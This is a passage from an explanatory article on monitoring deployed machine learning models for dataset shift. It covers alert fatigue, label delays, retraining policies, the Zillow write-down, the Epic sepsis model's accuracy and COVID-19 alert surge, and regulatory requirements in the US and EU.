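| Stored features | Consistency of each column | 3 |
| Features as the model receives them | Missing values, minimum and maximum, changes in distribution | 5 |
| Predictions | Share of positive predictions, changes in distribution | 6 |
| Actions | How often the company intervenes | 4 |
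| Outcomes | Purchases, customer satisfaction, losses prevented | 4 |

More of the teams monitored predictions than anything else, because a fault anywhere earlier in the pipeline tends to affect them. Black box shift detection relies on the same idea, but the teams often used a simpler rule. One team expected about 5% of its predictions to be positive and treated a jump to 20% as a sign of a problem with either the customers or the model.

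Data validation tools automate such rules by checking each batch for the expected columns, data types, ranges and share of missing values. According to *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021), TFX and similar systems for running models have these checks built in. A rule that ages must lie between 0 and 120 needs no reference sample, and when a batch violates it, the engineer knows which column to inspect. But the rule cannot detect a fault that replaces every age with 33.

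Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Those who tracked drift used Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and similar statistical comparisons, often through open-source tools such as Evidently AI and Alibi Detect. Respondents' remedies included retraining, pipeline changes and new features, but the study's summary lists neither reweighting nor correction for label shift.

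In that survey, 77% of respondents said they monitored their models, though some did so by hand or relied on user complaints. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which Naveed and colleagues cite, found that most models in use had no monitoring. Both results can be true, since a person may monitor one model and leave several others unmonitored. Neither survey drew a random sample of companies, so the true share remains unknown.

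Business outcomes are closest to what a company cares about, but they are hard to attribute to a model. Sales also depend on prices, seasons and advertising, and a model's effect may be small. One financial technology team keeps a control group, for which the model makes predictions but the company doesn't act on them, to see what would have happened without the model. Other teams could not do this because of regulation or the cost of not acting on some predictions.

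People often notice problems before any monitor detects them. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", one practitioner told Leest and colleagues. Underwood (2021), a Google engineer, warned at a reliability conference that many incidents are first discovered in public because model quality is so hard to monitor.

### Why engineers ignore most alarms

Shankar and colleagues' interviewees discussed false alarms more than any other problem. Many had put an alert on every input column and every output. One interviewee estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and could recall only one in years that had required getting up at night. New members of another team dreaded their first week on call so much that the team put two people on each shift, one of them there to learn. Engineers who receive too many alerts start to silence them and may then miss a real failure.

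Stricter significance thresholds do not solve this problem, because many of the alarms reflect real changes that do no harm. Suppose the streaming service compares two days with a million records each. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 0.05 level will raise an alarm if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds 0.2 percentage points. A Bonferroni correction for 300 features raises that threshold to only 0.3 points. Listening habits probably differ by more than that between a Sunday and a Monday.

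A team needs to know how large a change has to be to matter, and it can't learn this from a significance test. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that nobody knows how to set the thresholds. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, links alert fatigue to decisions teams make when they first set up their monitors.

One team in Leest and colleagues' study reduced false alarms by investigating a rise in missing values only when the model's predictions also shifted. This rule removes alarms about features the model barely uses, but it may miss a fault that affects only a few customers.

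Teams can use labels to check whether a change harms a model, but many labels arrive late. In Shankar and colleagues' interviews, delayed feedback was the most frequent data problem. An engineer in finance waited at least two weeks for outcomes, and some never came. Engineers who worked on recommendations didn't have this problem, because they could see within moments whether users clicked. In Naveed and colleagues' survey, missing labels and poor data together made up only 8% of the reported challenges, compared with 40% for the extra work and cost of monitoring. Only about a third of respondents answered that question, so the difference may reflect who replied and what kinds of models they ran.

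Even a correct alarm may reach people who cannot fix the cause, because data engineers usually own the tables while machine learning engineers watch the predictions. In one case, a settings change where source data entered the system increased false positives several steps later, and the team that saw the increase spent two weeks finding the cause. About 40% of Naveed and colleagues' respondents said that finding and fixing a problem usually took three days or more.

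The corrections also require engineers to assume which kind of shift has occurred, and they rarely have enough information to do so. Reweighting by input is right for covariate shift, reweighting by class is right for label shift, and neither is right for a broken data table. Leest and colleagues' participants could easily see that a distribution had moved but struggled to tell a fault from an ordinary change. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and concluded that the literature often overlooks the difficulties practitioners face.

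### A researcher's view of the gap

Zachary Lipton co-wrote the paper on black box shift estimation and *Failing Loudly*. In an interview for Weights & Biases, a company that sells machine learning tools, he called the way people currently handle shift clumsy and ad hoc (*Zack Chase Lipton — The Medical Machine Learning Landscape*). He also criticised researchers for using "generalisation" to mean both doing well on a random held-out set and coping with a changed distribution.

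Lipton gives an example of a well-chosen problem that largely avoids shift. Researchers in Uganda trained a network to recognise tuberculosis, malaria and intestinal parasites in microscope images, with an accuracy of about 99%. The need was clear because Africa had more microscopes than trained technicians. The health service could send every clinic the same microscope and phone camera, which would remove a major cause of covariate shift before the model was used.

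He also argued that researchers pay too little attention to what is worth predicting. A model that correctly diagnoses intensive care patients does not improve their care if their doctors already know the diagnosis. Similarly, several engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study judged models by product measures, such as how many customers leave, because a better accuracy score does not guarantee a better product.

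### Following one alarm

Suppose the streaming service's model normally predicts that 5% of subscribers will cancel, and one Monday the figure is 20%. The team should first check the pipeline, because data faults are common and often quick to confirm. Data faults were the main type of failure in six of the seven focus groups. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined years of outages in a large machine learning system. It traced 30% of the failures to causes specific to machine learning and 40% to problems common to all distributed computer systems, according to McGlohon (2021).

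The team would check row counts, missing values, the age of each table and any recent change to code or settings. Companies usually record such changes but rarely link them to alarms automatically. A map of how each table feeds the next makes the search faster. One bank's team used such a map to find the filter that had shrunk its sample. But a map helps only once someone starts looking for a problem. An online retailer that had one still took a few months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data.

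Next, the team should locate the change by splitting the predictions by country, device and type of customer. If only one country has shifted, the cause may be a holiday or a local competitor. If every group has shifted at once, an internal fault is more likely, though not certain, since a worldwide price rise would also affect every group. This clue helped the financial technology team trace a problem to an outage in a system it depended on. Analysts who follow the business day by day can often identify outside events such as holidays and price rises.

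If the cause is still unclear, the team should label a random sample. A fraud team could ask investigators to review a few hundred transactions, which is enough to detect a large rise in errors. The streaming service cannot do this because nobody yet knows which subscribers will cancel, so it has to estimate the rise in errors from data it already has.

### Separating a changed population from broken data

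A drop in recorded listening may mean that subscribers are listening less and are more likely to leave. It may also mean that the step matching subscribers to their listening events (a join) has failed and filled in zeros. The recorded features can look the same in both cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* addresses this ambiguity.

Suppose 10% of subscribers normally have no listening activity, and 40% of them cancel, compared with 5% of the rest, so 8.5% cancel overall. A failed join then sets the recorded activity of a random half of all subscribers to zero, so 55% appear inactive. Reweighting the old data to match this figure would give a predicted cancellation rate of 0.55 × 40% + 0.45 × 5% ≈ 24%. The true rate is still 8.5%, because most of the subscribers who appear inactive are listening as usual.

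The researchers studied this problem using real data from a streaming service. They estimated a model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, under three simulated changes. The table gives the average error of each estimate. Optimal transport here means pairing each new record with a similar old one and assuming that both have the same outcome.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
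|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was accurate when the population changed, and optimal transport was the most accurate when the data broke. When both happened, each did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. The proposed method therefore reproduces the two changes separately on old data with known labels:

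1. Use the pipeline's own records to find out which faults have occurred and how often. These records show, for example, whether a join succeeded, when a table was last refreshed and which version of the code ran.
2. Introduce the same faults into the labelled data at the same rates.
3. Reweight the labelled data to match the new population, using only information that the faults did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known labels. This estimates its current performance.
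5. Repeat the test with one fault removed. The difference estimates how much repairing that fault would help.

The experiments used the 12 datasets of the TableShift benchmark, as well as data on subscription cancellations, taxi trips and loan defaults. The populations in these data already differed between groups or periods, and the researchers added six kinds of faults, including missing fields, stale tables and changed units. The next table shows the gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data. The table omits taxi trips because that model predicts a duration.

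| Method | TableShift | Cancellations | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Reproducing the faults only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproducing the population change only | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Reproducing both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both changes gave the best estimates here, although on loan defaults its lead over optimal transport was tiny, and assuming no change gave slightly better estimates of the F1 score. The evidence is more consistent for choosing repairs, where allowing for the population change improved the average estimate of a repair's benefit for every combination of data, fault and measure in the study.

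In a longer example, the researchers followed a cancellation model for 12 weeks and introduced five overlapping faults. Labels took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, the join to the user profile table failed for many subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little because a changed payment code was doing more damage. In week 9, correcting the currency units was by far the most valuable repair. The full method identified it, but in a test that ignored the population change, the repair appeared slightly harmful. In week 12, refreshing an outdated activity table would have lowered the F1 score.

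The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. This fall was already in the original data, and the researchers could not establish its cause. Like any reweighting, the method cannot detect when similar subscribers start to behave differently. The researchers simulated all the faults and, in the main experiments, assumed the team had correctly identified them. When four faults occurred together and the team knew of only some, the estimates improved with each fault the team identified. In the published work, no company has yet tested the method on real incidents.

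### Choosing a response

Each response suits a different finding.

| What the team finds | Response | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is missing, late or in the wrong units | Repair the pipeline | The model keeps making errors until the repair is finished |
| Errors began with a new model or new settings | Roll back to the previous version | The previous version may be out of date |
| The model still ranks cases well, but its probabilities are too high or too low | Recalibrate | One correction may not suit every group |
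| The mix of inputs has changed, the relation to the label has not, and the model is simple | Reweight the old data and refit | Few old examples may resemble the new ones |
| The relation has changed, and there are enough sound new labels | Retrain | The new data may be corrupt or reflect a passing event |
| Errors are costly, and no tested remedy is ready | Withdraw the model | People or simple rules have to take over its work |

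If the change does no harm, the team can leave the model alone. Recalibration needs fewer labels than retraining because it adjusts only a few parameters. Under label shift, it may need no new labels.

A repair can take days, so some of the engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study kept an older or simpler model as a fallback. One team switches to its fallback automatically if the main model fails and the fallback is still performing within a set range. Another accepted lower profits from a weaker model to keep one running. A fallback offers little protection if it uses the same broken feature as the main model, so teams should check which inputs the two models share.

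### The case for retraining on a schedule

Many companies retrain without waiting for an alarm. The people Shankar and colleagues interviewed retrained at intervals from an hour to a few months, and none reported a scientific method for choosing the interval. One team needed three to four hours to train, so it started a new run as soon as the last one finished. Another retrained daily because one job a day was simple to manage.

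Scheduled retraining can be a sensible policy because it needs no detector and no decision about which kind of shift has occurred. It can also adapt a model to slow concept shift, which input monitors cannot detect, because the new labels reflect the new relation between inputs and labels. Most of the interviewees who discussed gradual drift were not worried about it and said frequent retraining had solved the problem.

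However, a retrained model is only as current as its labels. If outcomes take 37 days to arrive, a model retrained every night still learns from behaviour more than a month old. Ignoring the delay is worse. Suppose half the subscribers in the training data have not yet reached the date when a cancellation would appear, and the company counts them all as staying. If the true cancellation rate is 5%, the model will learn a rate of about 2.5%. One of the engineers described a similar bug, in which training ignored the delay in feedback.

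Retraining can also turn a temporary problem into a lasting one. The financial technology team that Leest and colleagues describe retrained on data that included a passing event. The model adapted to the event, and its performance fell when the event ended. Retraining on corrupted data can also cause lasting harm. If the streaming service retrained while its join was broken, the new model would learn that zero activity is a weak predictor of cancellation. After the repair, it would underestimate the risk that inactive subscribers will cancel.

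### Do safeguards against bad retraining pay off?

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy designed to prevent such mistakes. It allows retraining only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there is an alarm but either of the other conditions is not met, the policy alerts a person and keeps the current model.

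A retrained model first handles 20% of the traffic and then all of it, while the old model stays ready. Engineers call this a canary release. The policy rolls back if the new model is clearly worse than the old one, if it does worse than always guessing the most common class, or if the incoming data look corrupt. To become permanent, the new model must also pass

(a − b) / √(a + b) ≥ 1

where a counts the cases that only the new model gets right and b those that only the old model gets right. With a = 60 and b = 45, the result is 1.46, and the new model stays. After a rollback for corrupt data, the policy blocks retraining until the data have been clean for a while or a time limit expires.

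The researchers compared this policy with six others on eight real data streams and five partly artificial ones. They scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. The results did not support their expectation that the new policy would never be meaningfully worse than the simpler ones. When the penalty for retraining was low, policies with frequent retraining ranked highest, though no policy's rank differed significantly from the new policy's. When the penalty was higher, the new policy did better on four streams than periodic retraining, retraining after every alarm or doing nothing, but on each stream only within a limited range of penalties.

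The safeguards delay the switch to a new model. With the default settings and a label delay of 800 examples, the policy waits for 2,690 examples before it retrains and another 3,700 while it tests the new model. If the data change again within those 6,390 examples, the new model is already out of date when it takes over. When retraining counted the same as one wrong prediction, removing the canary release improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. The policy did worse than simpler retraining even on the stream designed to show the value of rollback, in which the data became corrupt.

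These results support frequent retraining where labels arrive soon, training is cheap and no single error does much harm, as in many recommendation systems. They are weaker evidence for frequent retraining in fraud detection or lending, where one bad model could cause a large loss in a day, because the score counted every wrong prediction equally and gave no extra weight to a sudden collapse. The policy did avoid many needless retrainings, since before a real shift began it retrained only an eighth to a third as often as a policy that responded to every alarm.

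### Was Zillow's loss a case of dataset shift?

Naveed and colleagues cite the failure of Zillow's house-pricing model as a reason to monitor machine learning systems. Zillow, an American property company, used price forecasts to buy homes, which it then renovated and resold. In November 2021 it announced it would close this business. In its letter to shareholders, it reported writing down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The company blamed the unpredictability of home prices.

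Dataset shift is plausibly part of the explanation. If the market changes, the same house sells for a different price, which is a concept shift for a model that relies on the house's features. A monitor that checked only floor area, age and location would not have raised an alarm. The labels also arrived late, because Zillow learned a home's resale price only after renovating and selling it.

But a company can lose money in this way without any shift. Suppose its estimates are $20,000 too high for half of all homes and $20,000 too low for the other half, so that the average error is zero. If owners know what their homes are worth and accept only the high offers, the company overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys, even in a stable market. Buying many homes while prices are volatile adds a risk that even a well-calibrated forecast cannot remove.

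The write-down is a total, so it doesn't show how much each cause contributed. To work that out, an analyst would need the forecast, the offer and the eventual sale price for each home, including homes whose owners turned the offer down. Forecast errors that grew over time on all homes would suggest shift. If the errors were steady but consistently worse on the homes Zillow bought, which owners chose to sell would be the better explanation, and retraining on more recent prices would not have fixed the problem.

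## Monitoring in hospitals, banks and government

Hospitals and similar institutions tend to respond to dataset shift more slowly than a streaming service, which can retrain or withdraw its model as soon as its engineers decide to. A hospital often buys a model from a vendor that keeps the training data and controls every update, and a regulator may have to approve changes. These institutions can also have trouble telling whether the data has shifted or the model never worked well, as happened with a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

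### The Epic sepsis model before the pandemic

Epic Systems sells health record software to many American hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their hospital's patients and published the results in 2021. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute, the study covered 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays over ten months in 2018 and 2019. Of those stays, 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The following table is calculated from these figures, and some entries are approximate.

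| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,100 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,800 |

The model therefore detected 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the AUC of Epic's tool as 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the article that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also used the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, as the onset of sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

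Part of the problem was the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, and the order raises the patient's score, so the alert may add nothing to what the doctor already suspects. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment.

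Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Singh thought Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis and its timing, not that it was wrong. Both AUC figures may therefore be correct, but the Michigan figure better reflects whether the model can find sepsis that doctors have not yet noticed, which is what a hospital needs to know.

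All of this could happen without the data changing after launch, so only a comparison with correctly labelled cases, not a test for shift, could have exposed the problem. Results also differed between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's AUC in external tests ranged from 47%, worse than guessing, to 83%.

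### What COVID-19 changed

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, using a threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

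| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the increase in the last column occurred because hospitals cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The cancellations don't explain the other 410 alerts a day, which were most likely due to the arrival of COVID-19 patients.

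The inputs had clearly shifted, but it is harder to establish whether the model had also become less accurate. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the shutdown to dataset shift. They call the alerts spurious and argue that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Singh co-wrote both this letter and the more cautious count of alerts that Wong, Cao and colleagues published four months later. They present dataset shift as a possible cause and acknowledge that they did not measure accuracy. They also point out that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so many alerts may have concerned seriously ill people.

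Whether a sepsis model's alerts for COVID-19 patients are false alarms depends partly on how the label is defined. If the model's task is to find bacterial sepsis, a high score for a feverish COVID-19 patient is a false alarm, and p(y|x) has changed. If the task is to find any infection that causes organ failure, many of the same alerts would be correct. Pausing the alerts could be reasonable in either case, because even correct alerts help little when nurses cannot keep up with them.

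### One model, four thresholds

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems that had made this adjustment. For each system, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Share of alerts that were correct |
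|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 65% to 84% on the same patients, and the new version did better at every site. But a threshold that suits one hospital may be badly wrong at another. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37.

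The results also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Who should notice a shift?

Finlayson and colleagues divide the work between clinicians, who see individual patients, and a committee that oversees the hospital's AI models. Their checklist covers changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. The table gives some of their examples.

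| Change | Example | What clinicians can report | What the committee can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New laboratory test | A more sensitive troponin test changes the meaning of a detectable level of this heart-damage marker | A change in how the hospital collects data | Check the model's outputs, and retrain if necessary |
| Software update | An update changes the definition of a variable | A model that behaves differently for some patients | Monitor inputs and outputs, and correct the definitions |
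| New treatment | Statins lower the risk of heart disease, so older models overestimate it | Risk estimates that are consistently too high or too low | Monitor accuracy and calibration |
| New payment rules | Higher payments lead hospitals to record sepsis more often | Models that depend on diagnosis codes | Ask about coming changes, and retrain if necessary |

They also recommend running a model silently in a new setting before staff see its output. Clinicians who report a problem should hear what the committee did about it, since they might otherwise stop reporting.

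Clinicians may quickly notice a flood of alerts but are less likely to notice errors in a small group of patients. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked in clinical informatics, medicine or computer science. One gave the example of a tool that fails for middle-aged Muslim women. A nurse might see only one such patient in several months, so each failure would look isolated. A legal expert compared relying on doctors to catch errors with taking every player except the goalkeeper off the field.

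The interviewees knew that models get worse over time, but none described a well-funded, structured system for monitoring them. A computer scientist recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice. A senior medical informatics officer said that about five years earlier the hospital had monitored nothing, and that it then started with one check a year. With annual checks, a shift that begins at a random time goes unnoticed for six months on average.

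### Do hospitals test for shift?

In 2024, 58.1% of hospitals evaluated or monitored models after introducing them, according to the national survey in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. The share that checked accuracy for all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024.

These figures are consistent with the interviews, because a hospital that checks its models once a year can still report that it monitors them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review that cites the same survey, adds that most of the hospitals that monitored their models had no continuous drift detection. It also describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUC averaged about 70% over 19 weeks but varied between 66% and 74% across four parts of that period, so a single check could have found either extreme.

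Methods for detecting shift in unlabelled data can run on hospital records. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used data on 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. To detect shifts, they applied the maximum mean discrepancy to the model's outputs. They chose this combination because it did best on artificial shifts.

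The detector found a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, after which the AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 12 percentage points. But it found no shift when two hospitals introduced a more sensitive troponin test, the change on the checklist above. Committees therefore shouldn't rely only on a list of known changes, since a less visible change in doctors' habits may matter more. The detector also found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, although tests on 14-day windows detected one in April 2020.

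The researchers also simulated updating the model when the detector raised an alarm. They report that during the pandemic this made the AUC 44 points higher than that of an unchanged model. The size of this gain is hard to believe. AUC cannot exceed 100%, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 56%, but the same paper reports AUCs of 75% to 87% for five disease groups. The researchers used only past records, so the updates did not affect any patient's care.

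Few hospitals have gone further. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists many technical proposals, including CUSUM charts and a system for chest X-rays that combines image features, scanner information and the model's predictions, but finds few recent reports on monitoring systems in operation.

### What the rules require

Official rules could make monitoring more uniform, but most of them leave the choice of method to the institution.

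| Rule or guidance | Test for shift | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| US plans for updating medical devices | Not required | The manufacturer proposes criteria for accepting an update | The manufacturer may make the listed updates |
| EU AI Act | No specific test, but providers must analyse performance data | None | Providers must correct unlawful systems, and users must suspend risky ones |
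| US federal agencies' use of AI | No specific test, but monitoring should look for changes in data and context | None | Agencies must reduce harms and stop uses that do not comply |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | No specific test, but banks should compare predictions with outcomes | The bank sets its own | Banks should adjust, recalibrate or replace a poor model |

#### Medical devices in the United States

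The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI models that count as medical devices. Its authorisation normally covers a particular version, and a significant change may require a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get certain changes approved in advance.

A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make a covered change without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

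The maker of a pneumonia model might expect hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could let the company recalibrate the model for each new type of scanner and release the updated model if it finds at least 90% of pneumonia cases in a fresh labelled test set. Adding tuberculosis as a new diagnosis would fall outside the plan. The plan would not oblige the company to look for new scanners, nor would it let hospitals change the model themselves. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not binding.

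The FDA has started to examine monitoring more directly. In September 2025 it asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect changes in inputs and outputs. The deadline for comments was 1 December 2025 (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The request does not propose or finalize any requirements (FDA, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*). *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that the FDA and European authorities stress monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance.

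#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires monitoring of high-risk systems. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to monitor how it operates. If that organisation has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

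The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's plans. If a system continues to learn after launch, its provider can describe the expected changes in the original assessment, and those changes then need no new assessment.

Under the original text, these duties would apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

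A separate EU regulation already requires surveillance of medical devices after sale. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes that the regulation makes manufacturers responsible for this surveillance. The study tested shift detection on retinal photographs and found methods that manufacturers could use. According to the paper, an outside auditor would find them harder to apply because they require technical knowledge of the product.

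#### US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) covers federal agencies' own use of AI. Its strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them afterwards. Monitoring should be able to detect changes in the system, its context and the associated data.

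Agencies had a year to adopt these practices. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. An agency could therefore have to withdraw a system for lack of monitoring, but it must still decide for itself what loss of accuracy is unacceptable.

#### Banks

Banks have dealt with these questions for longer. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. It asked banks to monitor whether changes in products, customers or markets meant that a model needed to be adjusted or replaced. It also asked them to compare predictions with outcomes and to ensure that people independent of a model's developers could challenge the model.

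The guidance addressed labels that arrive late. A bank may not know for years whether a borrower will repay a long loan, so it should also use early warning measures, such as missed payments in the first months.

Lenders often monitor their inputs and scores with the population stability index. The bank divides scores into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band at development, p, with the current share, q:

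PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

Suppose the shares in three bands change from 20%, 50% and 30% to 35%, 45% and 20%. The index is 0.084 + 0.005 + 0.041 = 0.13. By a common industry convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 a large change, so this result would merit a closer look.

The limits are fixed regardless of sample size. With ten bands and 100 applicants in each sample, the index averages about 0.18 even if nothing has changed, compared with about 0.002 for samples of 10,000. A small lender that uses the usual limits will get many false alarms. The index also can't detect concept shift.

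### What practitioners told NIST

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, looked at monitoring across the public and private sectors. Their report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They drew on three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on 87 papers. (An appendix gives a total attendance of over 250, but the figures for the individual workshops add up to 216.)

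Participants didn't know how to tell when a model was out of date. They often lacked reliable labels to check it against, and some asked whether anyone had established a baseline. Participants wanted a threshold for departures from that baseline that would trigger a review or correction. One participant was also unsure what an organisation should do after finding an anomaly.

Incentives often work against monitoring. Participants said that developers have little reason to build it if customers won't pay for it, and that companies gain little by reporting failures. Rules can also hinder monitoring. One participant described waiting months for permission to run a field study that was exempt from the usual review of research on people.

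Monitoring also takes money, computing power and expert staff. Participants had trouble hiring specialists and training existing employees. They warned that an organisation without enough expertise may monitor the wrong things and become overconfident.

Information rarely reaches everyone who needs it. A model's developer may not know how customers use it, and customers can't see its training data or internal workings. Activity logs could help, but they may contain personal data that an organisation can't legally share. No central body collects reports of flaws, and existing incident databases use different criteria.

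Participants did not agree on who should do the monitoring or who should fix the problems it finds, and Rao and colleagues list both as open questions. Their report sets no standards for monitoring and focuses mainly on generative AI. It is good evidence of the kinds of problems practitioners face, but not of how common each one is, because the participants were not a random sample.

### Why institutions find it hard to act

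When an organization buys a model, the people who could detect a shift often lack the data they would need. For example, the vendor of a sepsis model has the training data, while the hospital has the data on new patients, including their diagnoses. A vendor that sees only the model's scores cannot tell whether a rise in alerts means more sepsis or more false alarms.

A contract could solve part of this problem by requiring the vendor to supply summary statistics of the training data, give notice of every update and let the hospital export the model's scores for comparison with diagnoses. Hospitals can also compare a model's performance without exchanging patient records, as in the study of the second Epic model, where each site analysed its own patients and shared only the results.

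Responsibility for acting on an alarm is often unclear too. In interviews by Owens and colleagues, one machine learning researcher did not consider monitoring part of a researcher's job and thought hospital IT departments were too busy with old software. Doctors lack the time and training to evaluate a model. Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum. They also argue that hospitals may benefit from not monitoring their models, because hospitals are not always liable for harms they did not know about. This argument is an interpretation of a small set of interviews, and a lack of money and staff could cause the same neglect.

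One interviewee proposed a remedy from laboratory medicine. Under US rules, a hospital laboratory must check that a test works locally, even if the FDA has approved it, and must name a director who is responsible. A similar rule for AI would ensure that a specific person receives each alarm. That person would still need the authority to pause a model and access to the data to investigate it.

Organizations can also substitute documents for measurement. A hospital could have a monitoring plan, a committee and a signed annual review without knowing how many sepsis cases its model missed last month. An inspector can easily confirm that a plan exists but needs labelled cases to find out whether the model works. A better record would give the number of cases checked, the error rate with its margin of error, the limit that would trigger action and the name of the person who must act. One of the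 NIST participants asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures.

### The case for slow updates

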